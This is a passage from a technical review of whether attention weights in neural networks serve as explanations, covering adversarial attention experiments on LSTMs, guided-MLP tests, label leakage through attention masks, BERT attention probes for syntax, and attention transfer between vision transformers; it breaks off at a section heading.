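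| Dataset | JSD from base attention | TVD from base prediction | F1, adversary | F1, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Anaemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

Jain and Wallace's point therefore still holds in a stricter form. On IMDB, the divergence can rise to 0.615 while F1 stays at 0.905. On Diabetes, however, F1 drops to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, below that of the LSTM with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but say Jain and Wallace's version considerably exaggerates the effect. In a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the text-by-text search put all the weight on one arbitrary token, whereas the trained adversary gave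 several tokens weights above 0.1.

The base model and the adversary make almost the same predictions with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether either set of weights contains information about the words by giving both sets to a network that receives only the words, without their context.

### How the guided MLP works

The test network is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter called it a bag-of-word-vectors model in their conference talk, since it has no information about word order except what the attention weights provide.

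1. Train the LSTM with its attention layer on the labelled texts.
2. Run it on every text and save the weights $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that it assigns to the tokens. These are the guide weights.
3. Build a second network with no LSTM and no attention layer. It computes a vector for each token from that token's embedding alone, $h_i = \tanh(Wx_i + b)$.
4. Average the vectors with the guide weights, $c = \sum_i g_i h_i$, and predict the label from $c$.
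5. Train the second network on the same labels, leaving the guide weights fixed.
6. Test it on new texts, using the weights that the LSTM computes for those texts.

Because the output layer is linear, the guided MLP's score for a text is $\sum_i g_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score that token $i$ would get on its own. Each word has the same $s_i$ in every text. Suppose the MLP has learned scores of −1 for "not", 0 for "very" and 2 for "good". With equal weights, "not very good" scores 0.33 and is classified as positive. Replacing the equal weights with guide weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 changes the score to −0.19 and the classification to negative.

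Wiegreffe and Pinter compared four sets of weights: equal weights, weights the MLP learns itself, the base LSTM's weights, and the weights of the adversary trained with $\lambda = 0.001$. The MLP that learns its own weights is the same model as Jain and Wallace's average encoder. The last two rows below show the LSTM results from the first test for comparison.

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
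|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP | learned by the MLP | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP | from the base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP | from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM | learned by the LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |

On all four datasets, the MLP does better with the LSTM's weights than with its own, and better with its own than with equal weights. The differences are largest on Diabetes, where discharge summaries average 1,858 tokens and equal weighting puts very little weight on the few that matter. With equal weights, the MLP's F1 on Diabetes is 0.404, not far above the 0.33 it would get by diagnosing diabetes in every patient.

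The MLP with the LSTM's weights also outperforms the LSTM with equal weights, though on SST only by 0.002. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the attention module matters more than the word-level architecture on these datasets. But the MLP still depends on the LSTM encoder, because the attention layer computes the weights from the encoder's output. The comparison is therefore between giving the classifier context through the vectors and giving it context through the weights.

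The adversary's weights work much worse in the MLP on three of the datasets. On SST and IMDB they do worse than equal weights, and the SST score of 0.592 is below the 0.67 from calling every sentence positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training leads the attention layer to give more weight to useful tokens, and that the adversary loses this tendency while reproducing the original model's decisions. This fits the idea that a recurrent encoder spreads information across positions. The adversary can attend to an irrelevant word's position because the hidden vector there contains information from elsewhere in the text, but the MLP gets only the irrelevant word.

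### The exception on Anaemia

On Anaemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia, the adversary's weights do as well as the base model's (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter give two reasons. First, the data are skewed towards chronic cases, which make up 64% of the test records. Second, records that are positive for a diagnosis tend to contain a few words that indicate it, so an adversary has trouble finding other weights that still give the right prediction. At $\lambda = 0.001$, its attention was therefore closer to the base model's than on the other datasets, with a divergence of 0.58 where the others exceeded 0.61.

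The difference in divergence looks too small to explain the result by itself. IMDB's adversary, at 0.615, is only 0.04 further from its base model, and its weights give the MLP an F1 of 0.700. Repeated words may have contributed, because Jensen-Shannon divergence compares weights position by position. If a record mentions a telltale word twice and the adversary moves all the weight from one mention to the other, the divergence is at its maximum, but a network without context produces the same output. Anaemia records average over 2,000 tokens, easily long enough for words to repeat, but one would have to inspect the weights to know whether this happened.

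### How much the differences can bear

The guided MLP table has one value in each cell, with no spread over training runs. The SST test set has 1,725 sentences, so an F1 near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.009 from the choice of test sentences alone. The F1 difference of 0.007 between using the MLP's own weights and using the LSTM's is about a dozen sentences. Both networks classify the same sentences, which cancels some of the error, but the SST result could still easily be chance.

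The IMDB result is more convincing, because the gap is 0.017 and the standard error, with 4,356 test reviews, is about 0.0045. On Diabetes, only 319 of the 1,614 test patients have the diagnosis, which raises the standard error to roughly 0.02. The gain of 0.054 over the MLP's own weights is still fairly large relative to that error, and the gain of 0.349 over equal weights is far larger than sampling error could explain. The order is also the same on all four datasets, which is some further evidence, since this would happen one time in sixteen if the LSTM's weights were no better than the MLP's own.

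The larger unknown is how much the MLP's results would vary between LSTM training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already trained eight LSTMs per dataset, and could have measured this variation by using each one's weights as guides. This would have been especially useful on Diabetes, where the weights vary so much between runs. If eight different heat-maps all worked equally well in the MLP, that would matter a good deal for how to interpret any single one.

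### When the weights carry the answer

The MLP sees no context, but the attention weights it uses come from an LSTM that has processed each test text in full, so those weights may contain information about the text as a whole.

A small constructed example shows how far this can go. Suppose every text consists of two tokens, x and y. Positive texts read "x y" and negative texts read "y x", so the label depends only on the order. Neither token is informative, because both occur in every text. Now suppose the LSTM puts 0.9 of its attention on whichever token comes first. Written as (weight on x, weight on y), the guide weights are (0.9, 0.1) for positive texts and (0.1, 0.9) for negative ones. An MLP that scores x as +1 and y as −1 then gives

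$$0.9 \times (+1) + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (+1) + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8,$$

and is right every time.

With equal weights, both texts score 0. If the MLP learns its own weights, it still can't tell the texts apart, because it computes each token's attention score from that token alone and so gives x the same weight in both. The LSTM's weights would beat both alternatives by a wide margin, even though neither text contains an important token.

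This also holds for texts with more than two tokens. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so $\sum_i g_i s_i$ can take any value between the lowest and the highest token score in the text. If a text has both positive and negative token scores, as nearly every long review does, some weights give a positive answer and others a negative one. The MLP also learns its token scores while using the guide weights, so it can fit the scores to whatever pattern the weights follow. The token scores do have to differ, because if they were all the same, the average would be the same for any weights.

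Weights that depend on context can still mark the words that matter. The phrases "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so an LSTM needs context to attend to the adjective that isn't negated. When it does, its weights enable the MLP to classify both phrases correctly. But the guided MLP's F1 would be just as high in the x and y case, so a high score is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

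### Combinatorial shortcuts

Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, work out a general theory of this problem, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. They refer to a set of attention weights as a mask $m$, which multiplies the vectors $x$ of a text. An ideal explanation of the label $y$ is the mask that leaves the content from which one can best predict $y$:

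$$m^* = \arg\min_m \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x \odot m],\, y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss and $\odot$ multiplies each vector by its weight. To find this mask, one needs an unbiased estimate of the expected label for any combination of text and mask. A network could learn such an estimate from masks assigned at random, much as a randomised trial measures the effect of a treatment.

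Attention layers compute each mask from the text rather than assigning it at random, so later layers receive only selected combinations of text and mask. Bai and colleagues compare this to judging the health effects of uranium mining by how long miners live, when miners were stronger than average to begin with. The later layers can learn to predict the label from the mask, and the attention layer in turn learns to produce masks that make this easier. In the extreme case, the model highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever the words are.

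To show that this can happen, they trained classifiers on IMDB reviews with a restricted attention layer. The layer computed its query from the whole review but could place weight only on the first five tokens and on four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which they added to every review. The extra tokens carry no information about the film, so a layer that marks important content should give them no weight. The attention layer fed into either a simple sum ("pooling") or a recurrent convolutional network (RCNN), which accounts for position. The word vectors stayed fixed. The table shows the percentage of attention that went to each extra token in the training set, averaged over ten runs.

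| After attention | Review | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | positive | 68.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 68.3 |
| Pooling | negative | 0.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 | 93.5 |
| RCNN | positive | 16.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| RCNN | negative | 1.3 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 | 85.2 |

The pooling model learned the x and y solution by itself. Weight on "A" means positive, and weight on any of the other three letters means negative. The letters kept the same roles across runs, perhaps because the pretrained vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

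However, the design strongly favours a shortcut. The first five tokens of a review rarely show whether it is positive, so the attention layer had a query that contained the answer and almost no useful words to select. The experiment shows that shortcuts are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers, where the attention layer can attend to every word. Bai and colleagues also trained the attention layer and the later layers together, so the attention layer could learn to encode the answer in its weights and the later layers could learn to decode it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's LSTM learned its weights before the MLP existed, so those weights can't contain a code made for the MLP. The MLP could still use any regular relation between weights and labels that was already there, as it does in the x and y example.

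Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, criticise a class of evaluation methods on this point. A model retrained on the features that an explanation selected can learn to infer the label from which features were selected. They demonstrate the problem with L2X, a method that jointly trains a selector to pick a fixed number of input features and a predictor to use them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image and still reached 96.0% accuracy. The selector had in effect classified the digit and signalled the result by its choice of pixel. A predictor trained on random selections scored 11.4% on the same pixels, little better than chance.

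Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, random attention pretraining, resembles that control. It trains the later layers with random masks, which contain no information about the label, then freezes those layers and trains only the attention layer. But the number of possible masks is enormous and most of them hide everything useful, so the later layers may never learn the task well.

The second remedy, mask-neutral learning, keeps the usual masks but gives each training example the weight

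$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}.$$

Suppose half of all texts are positive, but 90% of texts with a certain mask are positive. A positive text with this mask then gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and a negative one gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. After weighting, the two classes are equally common for that mask, so the mask no longer predicts the label. The method assumes that, given the label and the mask, the rest of the text does not affect which combinations appear in training, and Bai and colleagues accept that this may not hold. It also needs a good estimate of $P(y \mid m)$, which keeps changing as the attention layer learns.

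Both remedies reduced the shortcut in the IMDB experiment. With pooling, pretraining lowered the attention on the extra tokens to 6.9% for positive and 20.6% for negative reviews, and mask-neutral learning lowered it to 6.5% and 6.7%. In the RCNN, mask-neutral learning left 20.5% of the attention on these tokens for positive reviews and 20.8% for negative ones. The positive figure is slightly higher than before, but the two are now almost equal, so the total no longer indicates the label.

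They also tried the remedies on a version of L2X whose selector receives the output of the model it is meant to explain. On IMDB, the selector chose ten words per review. Given only those words, the explained model repeated its original decision for 48.8% of reviews, about chance level. The selector tended to pick words like "and", or rare words that all share one "unknown" token. Random attention pretraining raised agreement to 97.1%, and mask-neutral learning raised it to 94.3%. On a task with images of the digits 3 and 8, mask-neutral learning raised agreement from 94.9% to 99.8%, but pretraining lowered it to 66.3%, probably because random pixels reveal too little about a digit for the later layers to learn from.

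### Controls for the guided MLP

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines the kind of leakage a control should detect. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label beyond what the selected features imply. In the x and y example, the presence of x leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5, but knowing that the LSTM singled out x raises it to 1.

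The most direct control is to train the MLP with weights that contain no such information and use the LSTM's weights only for the test. One could shuffle the LSTM's weights among the tokens of each training text, which keeps them just as uneven. An MLP trained this way would not learn to give x and y different scores, so it would do no better than chance when tested with the LSTM's weights. If the texts contain words like "terrible", however, the MLP would learn that they are negative even with shuffled weights, and test weights that fall on such words would improve its predictions.

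Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, ran a similar check on beer reviews. They trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each text, without training it to favour useful words, and a predictor to classify the reviews from these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training set. A second predictor, trained on full texts, got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the fragments held little sentiment. The first predictor didn't generalise well to new reviews, which suggests it had memorised many accidental patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter's scores come from test texts, so memorisation can't explain them, but a leak that works the same way in training and test texts could.

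Training on shuffled weights excludes arbitrary codes, but the attention weights can still leak the LSTM's decision in a subtler way. An LSTM might classify a mixed review as positive from its word order, then attend to "superb" and pass over "dull". The MLP would get the right answer from a positive word, even though the LSTM's decision had determined which word got the attention. The 97.1% agreement that Bai and colleagues report is open to the same doubt, since their selector had the answer and could select words to support it.

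To exclude this as well, one can remove context from the weights by averaging the attention scores that the LSTM gives each vocabulary word across the training set, then using these averages to compute the guide weights for new texts. Each word then has a fixed score, as in a context-free model, but the score comes from the LSTM. In the x and y example, both words get the same average, and the advantage disappears. On Diabetes, an F1 that stayed near 0.753 would mean that the LSTM's word scores were better than those the MLP could learn on its own, while a fall to about 0.699 would mean that the gain came from context. Of all these tests, this one bears most directly on whether the weights have a meaning outside their original context, but it also removes legitimate uses of context, as in "good, not bad".

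Another control could also test guide weights that encode only the LSTM's predicted label. For example, they could favour words from the first half of the alphabet when the LSTM predicts a positive label, and words from the second half when it predicts a negative one. If the MLP did as well with these weights as with the real ones, its F1 would be no evidence of token importance. The alphabet-based weights should fail with an MLP trained on shuffled weights, and this failure would confirm that the first control works.

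Wiegreffe and Pinter ran none of these controls, though their adversary partly serves as one. Its weights also come from an LSTM that processed the whole text, yet they work poorly in the MLP on three datasets. Access to the context is therefore not enough to make weights useful to the MLP. But the adversary's loss rewarded it for moving away from the base model's weights, so its poor results can't rule out that the base model's weights encode the answer.

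### What "not model-dependent" can mean

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". The results support part of this. A network with a different architecture and its own parameters predicts better with these weights than with equal ones, with clear improvements on Diabetes and IMDB. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary by-products of the LSTM. But the evidence comes from one receiving architecture, trained on the same texts and labels as the LSTM, so "useful to at least one other model" would be a safer wording.

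The phrase "token importance" is harder to defend, because the F1 scores don't show whether the weights are useful for marking informative words, bringing in context, or both. In their talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter say more cautiously that a high score means attention captures a relationship between inputs and output. That claim holds even for x and y, where the relationship lies in the order of the tokens.

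In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a short account for a general audience, Wiegreffe and Pinter warn that a heat-map over the original words can mislead, because the vector at each position may already mix information from several words.

The 2023 joint talk lists three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation: it must be necessary for good performance, be hard to manipulate, and succeed in uncontextualised settings. The x and y example shows that weights can pass the last test without marking any important token. The adversary gives a reason to doubt that faithful weights must pass it. The adversary's attention weights multiply its hidden vectors and affect its predictions exactly as the base model's do, so they are no less faithful as an account of which vectors it used. They fail in the MLP because the adversary can rely on a vector at the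 position of an unimportant word.

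## A transformer's attention maps used in another model

No published study seems to have repeated the guided MLP test with attention weights from BERT or another transformer. The test can't be applied directly because a guided MLP uses one distribution of weights per text. Wiegreffe and Pinter got one from their LSTM, but BERT's base version has 144 heads, each with a distribution for every token, so an experimenter would have to choose one distribution or find a way to combine them.

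The closest studies use many maps together. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gave BERT's attention maps to a small parser whose only other input was static word vectors. Two later image studies made one transformer use another's attention maps.

### Grammatical relations in single heads

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT learns about grammar from raw text. They used dependency parsing, the task of linking each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "she watched the film", "the" depends on "film", and "film" depends on "watched". Linguists call the word that another word depends on its head, but "parent" avoids confusion with attention heads.

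They began with a test that needs no training. For a given attention head, a word's predicted parent is the other word it attends to most. They also tried the opposite direction, from parent to dependent. On hand-parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal, the best single head predicts the right parent for 34.5% of words, not far above the 26.3% from always choosing the next word.

Some heads are much better at one particular relation. A head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule (such as "always choose the word two places to the left"). Another head in the same layer links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed-distance rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head is about as accurate as the best such rule (70.4% against 70.2%). A head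 in layer 5 finds a correct earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main words of the two phrases and 69% for a rule-based system.

The direct-object result bears on whether a position in a deep layer still stands for its word. By Brunner and colleagues' estimates, most of the vector at a position typically comes from other tokens by layer 8, yet the weight from the object's position still goes to the verb's position. The weights can evidently reflect relations between the original words even when the vectors they multiply are mixtures. The accuracy figures don't show what the head moves between the two positions.

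### A parser with attention maps and static word vectors

To find out how much grammar all the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained two small parsers on top of BERT, leaving BERT itself unchanged. The simpler parser has only the attention weights to go on:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \big(w_k\, \alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\, \alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ puts on word $j$ when word $i$ is the query. The parser learns two coefficients per head, $w_k$ and $u_k$, for a total of 288. Suppose one head has $u_k = 5$ and all the other coefficients are 0. If that head puts a weight of 0.9 on "film" and 0.05 on "watched" when "the" is the query, the parser gives "film" about $e^{4.5-0.25} \approx 70$ times the probability of "watched" as the parent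 of "the".

In this version, each head has the same coefficients for every pair of words, although a head that handles determiners is of little use for finding the parent of a verb. The fuller parser therefore computes the coefficients from the words:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} \big(W_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^k_{ij} + U_k (v_i \oplus v_j)\, \alpha^k_{ji}\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ come from GloVe, a set of static word vectors, and $\oplus$ joins them end to end. The rows $W_k$ and $U_k$ contain the learned parameters. The parser can rely on the determiner head for the pair "the" and "film", and it can rely on the direct-object head for "film" and "watched".

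The parser scores a pair of words using only their two static vectors and 288 attention weights. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence, or even the order of the two words, must come from the weights. The guided MLP also uses context-free vectors and gets its information about context through weights from a contextual network.

The table gives the share of words for which each parser finds the right parent, in per cent.

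| Parser | Correct parents |
|---|---|
| Always the next word to the right | 26 |
| GloVe vectors and attention maps from a randomly initialised BERT | 30 |
| GloVe vectors and the distance between the words | 58 |
| BERT's attention maps alone | 61 |
| GloVe vectors and BERT's attention maps | 77 |

The randomly initialised BERT keeps the trained word and position embeddings, but its other parameters are random. Its maps barely help the parser, so the 77% depends on what BERT's attention layers learned.

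### What the trained parser may add

A parser trained on hand-parsed sentences might learn grammar from them and rely little on BERT. The formula limits how much it can learn this way. If all attention weights had the same value, the exponent would reduce to $a \cdot v_i + b \cdot v_j$ for some learned vectors $a$ and $b$. The term $b \cdot v_j$ is the same for every candidate parent of word $j$, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. That leaves a single ranking of candidate parents for all the words in the sentence. Such a parser could learn that verbs are more often parents than commas are, but not that "the" attaches to a noun. The parser can match one word to another only through the attention weights. The 30% result with random maps is consistent with this analysis.

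The parser learns which heads to use for which words, and the experiment gives no evidence that BERT combines its heads in the same way. Some of the 77% also reflects simple word order. Nine of the heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on the previous or the next token, so the parser can tell from the maps which words are neighbours. The distance-based parser gets 58% without any attention maps, so a rough estimate of what the maps contribute beyond distance is 19 points. The estimate is rough because the distance-based parser is also a different kind of network, with a hidden layer that can match words directly. A better comparison would add the attention maps to the distance-based parser and leave everything else the same.

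A parser that another group had built on BERT's hidden vectors scored 80% on a related measure that ignores which word of a linked pair is the parent. Clark and colleagues infer from the similar scores that the vectors contain little syntax that isn't also in the attention maps, but they warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

They don't offer any of this as an explanation of BERT's predictions. They reply to Jain and Wallace that they study what a model has learned, and that finding a head that has learned a grammatical relation is interesting even if BERT doesn't always use it in a later task. The probe therefore doesn't settle the dispute over explanation, but it does show that BERT's attention weights are informative when combined with word vectors from a different source.

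### Attention Copy and Attention Distillation

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second network can do its own task using a transformer's attention maps. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The study's main model, ViT-L, has 24 layers with 16 heads each. It cuts an image into 196 patches and adds one extra token, so each attention map has 197 rows and 197 columns.

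In a transformer, a token can affect another token only through the attention maps. All other operations, including the computation of the value vectors, work on each token separately. A model can therefore use the attention maps from one network and everything else from another.

The teacher, the network that supplies the maps, learned without labels from the photographs in ImageNet-1K by masked autoencoding (MAE), which means filling in hidden patches. The student starts from random parameters and learns to name the object in each photograph. Li and colleagues connected the networks in two ways.

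In Attention Copy, layer $\ell$ of the student computes

$$\text{output}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}_{\text{teacher}}\, V^{(\ell)}_{\text{student}}.$$

The student takes its attention maps from a frozen teacher, so the maps for each image stay fixed. It learns its own value vectors and all its other token-by-token operations. The teacher must also process every new image at test time, because the student never computes maps itself.

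In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own queries, keys and maps. Its training loss has an extra term that penalises differences from the teacher's maps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\, h} H\big(A^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{teacher}},\, A^{(\ell,h)}_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when the two maps agree. The index $h$ runs over the heads, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to the task. In most runs, the sum covers only the first 18 layers. After training, the student works without the teacher.

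| Method | What comes from the teacher | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | nothing | 83.0 |
| Attention Copy | maps | 85.1 |
| Attention Copy, teacher fine-tuned on the labels | maps | 85.6 |
| Attention Distillation | maps, as training targets | 85.7 |
| Fine-tuning | all parameters | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning, the usual way to reuse a pre-trained network, starts from all of its parameters and continues training on the labels. It scores 2.7 points higher than training from scratch. Attention Copy gains 2.1 points over the same baseline, and Attention Distillation gains the full 2.7. Li and colleagues suggest that distillation does better because the student can depart from the teacher's maps where the task requires it. However, distillation also used 200 passes through the data, compared with 100 for copying.

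One worry about the guided MLP was that the LSTM's weights might encode the correct label, since the LSTM had learned the same labels. The MAE teacher was trained without labels, so its maps can't contain a class code learned from them. The maps may still reveal a good deal about the class. Those for one image contain about 15 million weights, and in the examples Li and colleagues show, they separate the object from its background. A student could learn to recognise some objects partly from the shape of the attention. This information would be genuine, but using it would differ from using a weight to decide how much a patch should count.

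A student can use the teacher's attention patterns without rebuilding the teacher's features. Using a standard similarity measure, Li and colleagues found that the vectors inside the students were about as unlike the fine-tuned network's as those of a network trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned network raised accuracy to 86.3%, which indicates that the two make somewhat different mistakes.

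### Which maps and which teachers work

Li and colleagues also averaged the teacher's maps in various ways before copying them. With a single set of maps for all images, accuracy fell to 79.7%, 3.3 points below training from scratch. With a single distribution for all the query tokens of an image, it fell to 79.9%. Averaging over heads gave 82.2%, and averaging over layers gave 82.7%.

The first of these averages removes the context from the weights, leaving only what depends on a patch's position. A student model forced to use only that does worse than one that learns its own attention. This result doesn't show that the same is true of text. The patch at a given position shows different things in different photographs, but a word keeps its identity from sentence to sentence, so averaging its attention scores over many texts could leave something useful.

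Accuracy rose as the student copied maps from more layers, and levelled off once it had those of the last 15. Later layers helped more than early ones. Copying 12 of the 16 heads in each layer worked nearly as well as copying all 16. The student reached 85.6% accuracy when it copied only the teacher's queries and learned its own keys, compared with 85.1% when it copied complete maps. The method evidently does not depend on reproducing the teacher's attention weights exactly.

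The choice of teacher made a large difference. The table compares several kinds of pre-training. DINO is a smaller model, with its own baseline.

| Teacher | From scratch | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP (matching images to captions) | 83.0 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| MAE (filling in patches) | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| MoCo-v3 (telling images apart) | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
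| DINO (matching views of an image) | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Random parameters | 83.0 | 72.7 | 76.3 | – |

Maps copied from an untrained network seriously hurt the student's performance, so the benefit doesn't come simply from fixing the maps. But Li and colleagues overstate the result when they write that attention transfer works for all the pre-training methods. With MoCo-v3 and DINO, copying the maps left the student slightly below the network trained from scratch, and distillation gained only 0.3 points. Copying from a smaller MAE teacher also fell short, reaching 82.0% compared with 82.5% for training from scratch. These differences are small and reported without error bars. Transfer clearly succeeded only with FLIP and the larger MAE models.

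Transfer was also weaker when the teacher and student learned from different images. On the iNaturalist collections, which show plants and animals, an ImageNet teacher's maps recovered 48% to 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. The absolute improvement was still large. On the 2017 collection, the student reached 69.1% accuracy with copied maps and 49.7% from scratch.

Li and colleagues also trained a student to reproduce the teacher's vectors instead of its maps, and it reached 81.3%. It is unclear whether this helped, because the table with this result lists 79.7% for training from scratch, without explanation, instead of the 83.0% reported everywhere else. Either way, this student scored more than four points below the one that matched maps.

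In a few preliminary runs, the student started from pre-trained parameters. FLIP's maps lifted a randomly initialised student to 86.6%, but one initialised with MAE's parameters reached only 84.2% with the same maps. The maps may work best when the student learns its features with them from the start.

### Teachers whose attention makes the student worse

*Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Compared with training from scratch, seven families improved the student and four made it worse: DINOv2, DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2. All the teachers reused from the earlier study belong to the successful families. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the teachers. S and B stand for small and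 base models, whose accuracy from scratch is 63.1% and 69.0%.

| Teacher | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT-S | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO-S | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3-S | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2-S | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2-S with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| BEiTv2-B | −4.5 | −1.7 |

The student lost the most, 5.1 points, under Attention Copy with the base-sized DINOv2 with registers. Results for small models had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points over three training runs, so even the smallest of these losses is unlikely to be due to chance.

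The gains are harder to compare with those of Li and colleagues because Qin and colleagues trained for only 20 passes through the data. Their base-sized network reaches 69.0% from scratch in that time, while Li and colleagues report 82.5% after longer training. A method that only speeds up learning would look very good at 20 passes. MoCo-v3 counts as a success in Qin and colleagues' study, although its copied maps fell short of the baseline in Li and colleagues' longer runs. The losses are more robust, because when Qin and colleagues extended training to 100 passes for four small teachers, using distillation, both of the failing teachers in this group remained below the baseline.

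They attribute the failures to a mismatch in architecture. Each failing family has components that the standard student lacks:

- DINOv2, with or without registers, uses LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each block by learned factors.
- CLIP applies an extra normalisation step before its first layer.
- BEiTv2 uses LayerScale and also a relative position bias, a learned number that it adds to each attention score according to the relative positions of the two patches.

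When Qin and colleagues gave the student the missing components, with random starting values, transfer succeeded for all four families. DINOv2-S now raised accuracy by 13.7 points under Attention Copy and 10.2 under Attention Distillation, relative to a student with the same components and no teacher. That student reaches 60.1%, below the standard student's 63.1%, so the components alone clearly aren't responsible for the gains. Attention Copy still beats the standard student by about 10.7 points.

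Differences in training data and objective explain the results less well. SigLIP2's attention maps transfer and CLIP's do not, although both models learned from images with captions. MAE and BEiTv2 both learned from ImageNet by predicting hidden patches, but only MAE's maps transfer. A stricter test would pre-train the same teacher twice, with and without the suspected component. Qin and colleagues describe this experiment but leave it for future work.

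### Maps or projection matrices?

The two studies may not mean the same thing by Attention Copy. For Li and colleagues, the student uses the teacher's maps. Qin and colleagues define the method as copying the teacher's "attention projection weights", the matrices that produce queries and keys, and keeping them frozen. Let $X_t$ be the vectors entering a layer of the teacher and $X_s$ those entering the same layer of the student. The student then uses one of these two maps:

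$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X_t W^Q (X_t W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X_s W^Q (X_s W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The left formula gives the teacher's map. The right one applies the teacher's matrices to the student's vectors, and can give a completely different map because the matrices were fitted to vectors the student doesn't have. Elsewhere in the paper, Qin and colleagues write that the student's maps under Attention Copy are the teacher's "by construction", which is true only of the left formula.

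One of their results can help decide between the two. With BEiTv2-B as the teacher, a student with LayerScale alone finished 2.1 points below the baseline under Attention Copy. Adding the relative position bias put it 17.9 points above the baseline. That bias acts on attention scores inside the softmax. A student that receives finished maps from the teacher uses no scores of its own, so the bias should have no effect. The 20-point jump makes sense only if the student was computing its own maps, presumably with the teacher's projection matrices.

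If so, the failures under Attention Copy show, unsurprisingly, that a teacher's matrices don't suit a student with another architecture. They don't show whether the finished maps of DINOv2 or CLIP would work in the original version of the test. Attention Distillation is defined the same way in both studies and is the better evidence about maps. Its losses in the table are below two points.

Even this evidence is somewhat mixed. Qin and colleagues compared the teacher's and student's maps after distillation. In the DINOv2-S experiment, the maps were almost identical in the first nine layers but differed sharply in the last three, so part of the failure could be that the standard student couldn't form the maps. But distilling only the first nine layers and leaving the last three free led to a larger loss, 3.2 points instead of 1.5. This supports Qin and colleagues' claim that a student can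 match a teacher's maps and still be unable to use them well.

### Good-looking maps and useful maps

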